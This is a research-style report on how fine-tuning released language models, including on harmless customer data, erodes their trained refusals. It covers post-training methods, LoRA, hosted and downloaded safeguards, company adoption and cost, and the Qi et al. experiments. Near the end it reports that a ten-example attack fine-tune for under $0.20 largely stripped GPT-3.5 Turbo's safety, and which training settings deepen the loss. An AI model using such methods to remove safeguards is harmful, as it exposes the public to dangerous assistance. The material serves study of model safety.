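# Commercial fine-tuning and the loss of safety training in released AI models

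## What safety training is and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Companies use it to turn a general language model into a product, such as a support assistant or a tool for reading contracts. These models have usually already had safety training, in which the developer teaches them to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. Fine-tuning and safety training both adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a brief for policymakers, warned that fine-tuning can damage safety training even when the customer's data is harmless.

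Suppose a furniture retailer downloads a model that refuses to write malware or explain how to make a bomb. The retailer trains it on 5,000 customer-service chats about late deliveries and refunds, then puts it on its website. None of the chats contains a dangerous request or a refusal of one. The training may weaken the model's refusals even though nobody at the retailer intended it to, and checking whether the model quotes the right returns policy would not reveal the change. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

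### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is first pretrained on a very large amount of text, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a quiz question about a capital city. Instead of answering, a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Italy?", because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. A base model also hasn't learned to refuse requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the misinformation and toxicity of base models to the fact that prediction was their only training objective, so they reproduce whatever patterns the text contained.

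Post-training covers everything that comes afterwards. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. For safety the developer mixes harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into a larger stock of ordinary requests paired with useful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, writes the objective as a weighted sum, which in words is

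total loss = λ × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − λ) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

where the loss is large when the model gives the example reply a low probability, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger λ puts more weight on refusing and may cost usefulness.

Training on preferences usually comes next. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those marks, and the language model is then trained to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes how such pairs can teach refusal. The model answers a harmful prompt several times, and if it produces both a refusal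 and an unsafe reply, the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the unsafe reply the rejected one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. In practice the order is less tidy, because production teams keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

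Few developers publish enough to show where in this sequence the refusals appear, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models for every stage of a model family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). For the larger of the family's two sizes, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine. Safety prompts are a small part of the post-training data. For the Instruct version, which answers directly, safety collections supply 110,295 of 2,152,112 supervised prompts (about 5%) and 26,671 of 259,922 preference prompts (about 10%).

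In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 at each stage with harmful requests from two collections, SORRY-Bench (440 requests in 44 categories) and AILuminate (1,200 requests). A judge model, an AI model that scores another model's replies, labeled each final answer safe or unsafe. The Think version reasons at length before it answers.

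| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Almost all of the fall in the unsafe rate comes with supervised fine-tuning. For the Instruct model it comes in two steps, because the developers started that model's supervised stage from the Think model's. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not bring either back down to the 3.0% and 4.8% of the Instruct model's supervised stage. The changes are smaller on the developers' own safety score, where higher is safer: 89.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 89.9 after DPO, and 87.6 at the end. The base model's 39.0% also needs careful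 interpretation, because a judge that checks for harmful help will rate an off-topic response as safe even though the model hasn't refused the request.

The Olmo team also used reinforcement learning to train several models directly from the base model, without the supervised and preference stages. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 10.3% for the model trained to follow precise instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The models' training data differ in too many ways to explain this spread, but its size suggests that making a model more capable does not reliably teach it to refuse.

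A model's learned refusals are stored in its weights, which further training alters. The file contains no list of forbidden topics and no separate part that a company could lock. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) looks for the circuits that carry out refusal among the ordinary components that those weights make up: the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the layers between them.

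### Four ways to train a released model further

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The company supplies pairs of prompt and reply, and training repeatedly nudges the weights so as to raise

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the log-probability of each token yₜ of the reply, given the prompt x and the reply so far. For the retailer, x is a customer's complaint and y is what its staff wrote back. Set this beside the safety objective above and the difference is plain: the retailer is training with λ at zero. Nothing in its sum rewards a refusal, though nothing directly penalises one either. The quantities are lopsided too, but in the other direction. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50, a tiny file next to the 110,295 safety prompts that went into Olmo 3 Instruct.

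Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and each customised copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. The model then runs on

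W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that scales the add-on. B starts at zero, so at the first step W′ equals W and the model behaves exactly as its developer left it.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A holds the same number. Together they have 131,072 numbers to train, 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, with add-ons on only two kinds of matrix, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

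W′ can differ from W in all 16.8 million entries, even though LoRA trains only 0.78% as many numbers, because the product BA is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and in general none of its entries is zero. The low rank restricts the pattern of the change but not its size. LoRA preserves the original W, which the company can get back by removing the add-on, but the retailer's customers use the model with W′.

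In reinforcement fine-tuning, the company supplies tasks and a way to grade the model's answers, rather than example answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the training process samples many answers to each task and reinforces the best. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time and cannot earn the reward with a lucky guess.

Finally, continued pretraining returns to plain text instead of questions and answers. A company with a large archive of manuals or court judgments trains the model to predict each next token in the archive. Developers do something similar. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text after the main pretraining run, but before teaching it to refuse. A company that starts from a released model does this training after the model has learned to refuse.

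Most commercial work is lighter than this. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing safety under fine-tuning, describes the usual arrangement. The provider first trains the model with instruction tuning and human feedback, and the model then gets a brief second round of training on the customer's data, typically with LoRA. The expensive preference training is not repeated, and the provider assumes that the model's refusals will survive.

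### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A company can fine-tune a model without having its weights. It uploads a file of examples to the provider, the provider trains a private copy on its own machines, and the company uses that copy over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so the company can download them and train and use the model as it likes. The safeguards around the model are very different in the two cases, though the training computation may be the same.

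A hosting provider can apply safeguards before training, after training and while the model is in use. Microsoft checks the training file and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it. The retailer's transcripts would pass the file check because they contain nothing harmful, so the test of the finished model is the one that matters here. Once the model is in use, the provider still handles every request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misaligned behaviour among the company's safeguards, and OpenAI also offers customers a free moderation tool. A provider can also close an abusive account or withdraw a model. Fine-tuning does not remove any of these safeguards, because they are separate from the model's weights.

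These safety tests are not always well calibrated. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model fine-tuned on data-analysis queries and plans had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer added that an older dataset that had once passed now failed too, with the same settings. A reply announced that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

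The provider's filters, monitoring and threat of a ban work only while the provider stands between the model and its users, so they no longer apply once someone downloads the weights and runs the model independently. Markovic quotes the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper as conceding that such safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, states that OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access after release, and that some businesses will have to build extra safeguards to match those of its hosted service. The downloaded models keep their trained refusals, though these may not last. They also lack some dangerous knowledge because OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and fine-tuning on a furniture retailer's customer chats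 will not restore it.

So the same loss of refusals matters more in a downloaded model, unless the company using it has built its own filters. Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. This is accurate for the weights but less accurate for the filters around them. Hosted fine-tuning has since become less available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027, although existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft has extended training on two older OpenAI models for current customers.

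### Measuring the loss

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from security research and is slightly misleading here, since the retailer's model may have no attacker. Latif and colleagues use the term "unsafe rate" for much the same measure, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses "harmful compliance".

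Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to the retailer's original model and it answers 10 of them, for an attack success rate of 5%. The fine-tuned model answers 46, or 23%. The safety loss is the difference, 18 percentage points. That would exceed the 10-point threshold that *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* sets for counting a model's refusals as weakened.

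Now the tester sends 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The original model refuses 12 and the fine-tuned model refuses 3, so over-refusal, the share of such requests that a model refuses, has fallen from 12% to 3%. Customers would notice and welcome this second change. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

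Missing answers can also make a model's unsafe rate misleading. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that often ran on without reaching a final answer. On AILuminate, 18.3% of the answers it did give were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though the model had refused no more requests.

With these measures, the common worry that companies are casually removing safety training from released models can be divided into four questions, whose answers may differ. The first is whether fine-tuning is common, since a large effect in the laboratory matters less if few products use fine-tuned models. The second is whether it is cheap enough for a firm with no safety staff or testing budget. The third is whether fine-tuning on harmless data reduces safety, and if so, by how much and on which tests. The fourth is whether the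 developer or the company can prevent the loss or repair it afterwards without spending more money or giving up more usefulness than a business would accept.

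## How widely companies fine-tune, why, and at what cost

In 2026 some software companies moved much of their work from rented models to released models that they had fine-tuned themselves. Most large firms did not, and OpenAI began to close the fine-tuning service it had sold to thousands of organisations. Few firms seem to fine-tune intensively, but some of those that do have very large numbers of users.

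### Companies that replaced rented models

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team compared candidate base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. Cursor then continued pretraining on mostly code, added a short supervised stage on coding tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning that updated every weight. In that last stage, the model worked through problems in simulations of real Cursor sessions and was rewarded for correct and concise code, as well as for coding style and communication.

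Cursor's training of Composer 2 was on a far larger scale than a retailer's fine-tuning on 5,000 customer chats. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a statement by Cursor's Lee Robinson that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the original. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower measure. If eWEEK's version is correct, Cursor used about three times as much computation on Composer 2 as had gone into Kimi K2.5, which is more than the term "fine-tuning" suggests.

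Cursor's motive was commercial. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also buys their models, so its rivals influence its prices and margins. At launch, Cursor's Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The Decoder lists Claude Opus 4.6 at ten times those prices.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, had a more urgent reason. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so Harvey went from spending about 50 cents for each dollar it earned to spending $1.50. Customers used its agents far more after an update in March, and Harvey paid outside developers for the tokens. The margin figures come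 from one unnamed person, and Harvey declined to comment on its finances.

Harvey introduced Tenet, its fine-tuned version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on 20 August, according to Moonshot. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the training, which used reinforcement learning with a rank-64 LoRA add-on across the whole network and about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. In each assignment, the model gets a short instruction of the kind a partner might send, a folder of client documents, and tools for searching and drafting. Another AI model grades the work against an expert's checklist, which has 50 points on average. Harvey used no customer data. It hired lawyers to invent the disputes and case files, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

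Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, reports that Tenet satisfied every point on the checklist in 19.7% of held-out assignments, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. Some of that gain may come from the software around the model, because Harvey ran Tenet with an extra tool for marking work as finished and took the Kimi K3 score from an outside leaderboard. On another legal test, APEX Agents, the published scores are 58.8% for Kimi K3 and 74.0% for Tenet. Harvey disclosed that the original model scores 67.5% when it runs in Harvey's own software, so only 6.5 of the 15.2 points can be attributed to the training.

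Tenet also costs slightly more to run than the original model, at $5.92 per assignment against $5.62, so the training itself did not lower Harvey's bill. Switching from closed models to open weights can lower it, and the training is meant to make the cheaper model good enough to switch to. Harvey's narrower projects show this more clearly. In one, it trained a system with another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to extract facts from thousands of documents into a table. The system beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answer quality, at roughly a tenth of their cost per cell.

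According to Constantin, Harvey's margin turned positive again after the company launched Tenet and made other changes to its use of AI. It is unclear how much Tenet contributed. Harvey presented it as a research preview and wrote in the same post that it still needed more computing power to bring this work into production. The margin had already recovered a month later, so the other changes probably account for much of the recovery.

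### Speed, specialist knowledge and private data

Decagon is the closest real counterpart to the furniture retailer, because it sells AI agents for customer service. Lu (2026) reported in March, in *Introducing Decagon Labs*, that over 80% of the company's model traffic ran on models it had trained itself. Each of these models has a narrow task, such as detecting that a caller has stopped speaking, carrying out a refund procedure or catching an invented fact. Its chief executive, Zhang (2026), wrote in July, in *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise*, that about 90% of its workloads ran on open models. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a company can use an open model without training it. The original models are not named in either post.

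Zhang says that training small models saves Decagon money, but that cost was not the main reason for doing it. According to Zhang, Decagon needs small, fast models because nobody will use a telephone agent that takes eight seconds to reply each time. Small models were not accurate enough for its customers until Decagon trained them heavily on the exact task, and the large laboratories do not let Decagon train their best models the way it wants.

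Ramp, an expense-management company, has a similar use for small models. Constantin describes it as considering model training for the first time, and quotes co-chief executive Karim Atiyeh: "It made absolutely no sense a year ago." But Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search* describes Fast Ask, a model with 35 billion weights that Ramp had already trained by reinforcement learning to find information in financial spreadsheets. Perhaps Atiyeh was thinking of something larger than a search tool. Fast Ask was 27% faster and 4% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, and the gains appeared within hours of training. Prime Intellect sells the service Ramp used to train the model, so it had good reason to pick a flattering comparison.

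Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, wanted a model with more knowledge of law and tax. A team of no more than three dozen people built its Thomson models from two sizes of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the process, based on an interview with Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron. The team first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA training. The models improved on the tasks the team had chosen but got worse at others. The team then moved to continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens of mixed text, followed by several stages of post-training in which it trained the model to use the company's own research tools.

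The gains over the original are moderate. *Thomson* (2026) reports that the smaller Thomson model averages 74.6 across all benchmarks, against 71.7 for the Qwen model of the same size, and 82.6 against 77.3 on tax. It scores slightly below the original on LegalBench, a long-standing collection of legal tasks (79.9 against 80.3), and is a little weaker across languages. Further gains may be possible, since Thomson Reuters (2026) reports having used less than a tenth of its content so far.

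Another reason for the training, a Thomson Reuters researcher told SiliconANGLE, is that an open model would not necessarily match the company's values without it. A company may therefore reasonably see fine-tuning as a way to improve a model's behaviour, but scores for legal research and tax questions cannot confirm that it does so.

For Abridge, whose software writes up conversations between doctors and patients, privacy matters more. It is developing a model from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family through pretraining, mid-training and post-training on de-identified data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nvidia, Abridge collaborate to develop healthcare-specific AI model*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Taps Abridge to Train AI on Real Doctor Visits* reports that running the model on Abridge's own hardware limits how far patient data travels and cuts costs. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the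 project because it supplies the original model and the chips, and its venture arm has invested in Abridge (Fortune, 2026).

These cases show that profitable or well-funded companies in several industries now build important products this way, but not how typical such companies are. Firms announce the models that worked, usually together with a partner that sells the training, and seldom write about the ones they abandoned.

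Some companies do not disclose which model they fine-tuned. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Outsiders examined the model and identified its origin within days. Moonshot then confirmed it in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), which added that Cursor had access under an authorised commercial partnership. Intercom, another customer-service company, whose service resolves two million customer queries a week, told VentureBeat that its Fin Apex model began as an open-weight model but would not say which. An outsider who wanted to compare Fin Apex's refusals with those of the original model would not know which model to download.

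### Counting beyond the announcements

The number of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open-weight models, is an unreliable measure of commercial fine-tuning. Uploaders can name the model theirs is derived from, so anyone can count the published descendants of Qwen or Llama. But that count includes students' weekend experiments and may include compressed copies that nobody has fine-tuned. It also omits Composer 2, which Cursor offers only through its own products. Zhang mentions that a third of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on the site, but a company can open an account without training anything.

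Surveys and traffic figures avoid some of these problems. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers around the world. For *2026 State of AI* (2026), the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed executives whose companies build AI products. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports traffic through Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many models. Zhang gives a figure for spending by large organisations but doesn't name its source.

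| Source | What it counts | Result | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Developers (1,411 answered on difficulties) | 79% use open models; 18% report difficulty fine-tuning or customising | Promotes open-source AI |
| ICONIQ | About 300 executives building AI products | 14% rely mainly on developing their own models to stand out | Has invested in some of the companies surveyed |
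| Vaughan-Nichols | Vercel gateway traffic, August 2026 | Open-weight models have 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending | Vercel runs the gateway |
| Zhang | Enterprise spending on language models | Open models have 11%, down from 19% a year earlier | Runs a company that fine-tunes open models |

None of these results measures the share of firms that fine-tune. Mozilla's 79% includes everyone who uses an open model without modifying it. The 18% who report difficulty may have tried and struggled, or looked at the work involved and given up. ICONIQ's 14% probably understates fine-tuning, because executives were choosing the main thing that sets their product apart. A company like Decagon might train dozens of models and still answer that its strength lies in its customers' workflows, as 49% of respondents did in some form. ICONIQ also reports that many companies in its network send most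 of their work to "smaller or fine-tuned models", but that phrase covers two different choices.

Price explains much of the apparent contradiction between the spending and traffic figures. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens but received 14% of the spending, and closed models accounted for the rest. A closed token therefore cost about eight times as much as an open one on average. With that price difference, open models can lose share of spending while they gain share of use. Vercel's customers are also unlikely to resemble a bank or an insurer, because they are developers who chose a gateway to many models.

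Large firms, however, reportedly make little use of open-weight models. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, wrote in August that they are "far from the norm" in enterprise AI, apart from niches such as highly regulated industries. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that clients constantly ask about the models but that there is little use at scale. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, saw "marginal but meaningful" growth in business spending on the models, with spikes whenever a new Chinese model attracts attention.

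Kulp's reporting implies that fairly few large firms fine-tune open-weight models, because fairly few use them at all. Analysts at Forrester, which sells advice to such firms, are enthusiastic about fine-tuned models but still describe their release as "a relative trickle across most enterprises". Their examples include the insurer Travelers, which has a model for underwriting, and the Indian company Tech Mahindra, which has one for Hindi.

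The same large firms may be using fine-tuned models that others trained. A law firm that has never trained a model can buy software from Harvey or Thomson Reuters, and a bank's programmers can use Cursor. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, put Cursor at more than a million daily users and around 50,000 enterprise customers in March. A survey asking those customers whether they fine-tune would miss most of the people affected by Cursor's training.

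### OpenAI's withdrawal, and the case for prompting instead

OpenAI's decision to leave the fine-tuning business is the best evidence that the method has declined. By OpenAI's count, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service by April 2024. That total must include many trials that never reached a customer, but it shows how widely firms had tried fine-tuning.

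OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, but many of their models will stop working on 14 January, when OpenAI retires the underlying GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Microsoft will keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running on its own service until 31 March 2027.

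*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so it was seeing fewer uses that need fine-tuning. This explanation is convincing for many small jobs. A firm that once needed several hundred examples to get replies in its house style can now describe the style in a paragraph, and can change it the next day without training anything.

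The improvement in newer models, which OpenAI cited, does not fully explain demand for fine-tuning. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer pointed out that the service offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. Nobody could fine-tune the newer models. Customers may have left partly because the available models were getting old.

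Harvey's history still supports OpenAI's argument. Before Tenet, it had another custom legal model, which it dropped after general models beat it on Harvey's own legal benchmark, according to Sacra's *Workflow Ownership Replaces Model Moat*. On a smaller scale, ZenML's *Building Production AI Agents at Enterprise Scale with Open Source Models* reports that newer models at Decagon can now handle, without fine-tuning, tasks that once required a custom model. A company can also move away from fine-tuning by training its own model from scratch. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 again, with 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as before, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

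Prompting has limits when a model lacks the knowledge it needs. Lorica describes C3 AI, a business-software company whose internal programming system does not appear in public training data. Models that could look up the relevant documentation passed 11% of C3 AI's coding tests. Agents and tools raised leading models to about 60%, but each answer then took roughly two minutes. C3 AI chose to train the knowledge into its models instead, and has done so through five generations as better open models appeared. The company used its own tests and was defending a decision it had already made, but the delay alone would make the agent approach impractical for many products.

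Fine-tuning can shrink at OpenAI and grow elsewhere because customers want different things from it. Some wanted a format, a tone or a simple classification, which better general models now provide. Others want to run a small model very fast, stop paying a competitor for every token, or train inside their own product with their own tools. OpenAI's service suited them poorly even when it was open, since a fine-tuned GPT model still runs on OpenAI's machines at OpenAI's prices. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss sees a similar division, in which a tiny elite trains more than ever while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Arize and Tessl, which published the article, both sell to the second group, but the company cases fit Voss's description well.

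A survey of firms could show fine-tuning declining while a measurement of traffic shows it growing. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 firms each have a fine-tuned model that answers 1,000 requests a day. Then 990 of them go back to prompting, and the other ten move to open weights and grow until each firm's model answers a million requests a day. The number of firms that fine-tune has fallen by 99%, but the number of requests that fine-tuned models answer has risen tenfold, from one million to ten million a day.

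Zhang expects the second group to grow slowly over many years as more companies learn exactly what they need from a model. Zhang says new uses start on the most capable general model and move to a small trained one after the company has settled the task and collected enough data. Decagon would benefit if customers believed this, but Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, which releases open models, gave Kulp much the same account. Beltagy said interest comes from companies that are past the prototype stage, have steady traffic and want to cut costs, and from companies in regulated industries that must keep their data in-house.

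### What a small job and a large one cost

A hosted service usually charges for training by the token, so the cost of a small job is

cost = tokens in the examples × number of passes × price per token

If the furniture retailer's 5,000 chats average 400 tokens each, they contain 2 million tokens, and three passes through them make 6 million. Cursor charges $0.50 per million tokens for a model with a trillion weights to read text, which gives a rough idea of the rate. Training takes up to about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. That suggests about $1.50 per million tokens, or $9 for the whole job. The estimate is crude, because a training service has its own overheads and profits, and a minimum charge could matter more than the rate. Even at ten times the estimate, the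 retailer would pay $90.

The retailer would not need to own any hardware either. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, runs a service called Tinker that trains open-weight models on the company's computers. A customer can switch models by changing a single piece of text in the code, as The Decoder explained when Tinker opened. In July 2026 the company released an open-weight model, Inkling, and immediately offered it for fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

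Tenet is at the other end of the scale. Harvey trained it on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, over two months. If they ran without a break for 60 days, that makes

150 GPUs × 24 hours × 60 days = 216,000 GPU-hours

The run would cost $1.08 million at an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour, about $650,000 at $3, and about $1.7 million at $8. It is expensive even with LoRA because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the attempts that the judge grades. Harvey reports more than 10,000 attempts in a single pass through its assignments, and Fireworks AI says each one took over 100,000 generated tokens. That makes more than a billion tokens per pass, compared with 6 million for the retailer's entire job.

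Computing is the smaller part of the cost of a serious fine-tuning project. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for its final run, which used at most 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Hron estimates that the whole two-year effort, including staff and infrastructure, cost about $40 million. The resulting model handles between 5% and 10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for legal work, and other companies' models still handle the rest. The Thomson Reuters model is used mostly to review large sets of documents.

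Some options fall between these extremes. Reddit trained a content moderation model with Nova Forge, an Amazon service that supplies partly trained models and manages the training. Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year, according to a CNBC report that Lorica links to. Licences can add to the cost. Kimi K3 is free to download and modify, but a company offering models as a service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, according to The Next Web. For comparison, Harvey's revenue is running at more than $350 million a year.

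The price of training is not much of an obstacle for an ordinary firm. Developers in Mozilla's survey complained most often about infrastructure costs (27%) and security, privacy or compliance (26%), and less often about fine-tuning itself. Zhang lists the obstacles as expertise, data and a use large enough to justify the effort. A firm has to find engineers who can choose a model, prepare the examples and keep the fine-tuned model running for years.

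It also needs people who can tell whether the training has damaged anything. Thomson Reuters had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts to call on, and tests that could show when a model was getting better at law but worse at something else. The retailer has a $9 training job and perhaps one engineer. Paying for an afternoon of comparing the model's refusals before and after training would cost more than the training itself, and restoring any lost refusals would cost even more.

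## Experiments that fine-tune on harmless data

Researchers test how harmless training affects a model's refusals by sending a fixed list of harmful requests to the original model, fine-tuning it on data with nothing harmful in it, and sending the same list to the fine-tuned model. They keep the judge, the text-generation settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of each request) the same both times. Only the weights differ, so a rise in harmful replies must come from the training, though chance in a single training run can make the rise larger or smaller.

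### The founding study

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran this test on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service. Both models are now obsolete, but Llama-2 remained a common test subject in later experiments.

Qi and colleagues trained on two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. An older OpenAI model had written the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and employees of the software company Databricks had written the 15,000 in Dolly. To imitate a customer who had given safety no thought, Qi and colleagues deleted the examples that touched on safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. The deletion probably makes the measured loss of safety somewhat larger, because some of those examples would have reinforced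 the model's refusals. But it is still a fair imitation of the furniture retailer's data, because the retailer's chats contain no refusals of dangerous requests either.

The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything the user asked), and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5. Four of the researchers graded 400 replies between them to check GPT-4's grades. Their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.79 on whether a reply was harmful but only 0.54 on the exact grade, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

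One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from 18 of the 330 requests to 105. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from one request to 53. Dolly raised the rate somewhat less in both models. Training Llama-2 to read images, using questions about pictures, raised its rate from zero to 18.8%. The loss of safety varied by category, and both models were weaker on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on the other categories.

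A deliberate attack that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate much less, but customers who upload such data have no reason to expect any loss of safety.

Two training settings made a large difference: the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes between updates. Llama-2's rate was 16.1% with Meta's recommended settings. With a learning rate two and a half times as high and batches of 16 examples instead of 128, the same data produced a rate of 46.4%. Small batches need less memory, so a firm with modest hardware may choose them. Longer training did not raise the rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca and 23.0% after five, possibly because the model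 had memorised the examples and become worse at answering anything else, including harmful requests.

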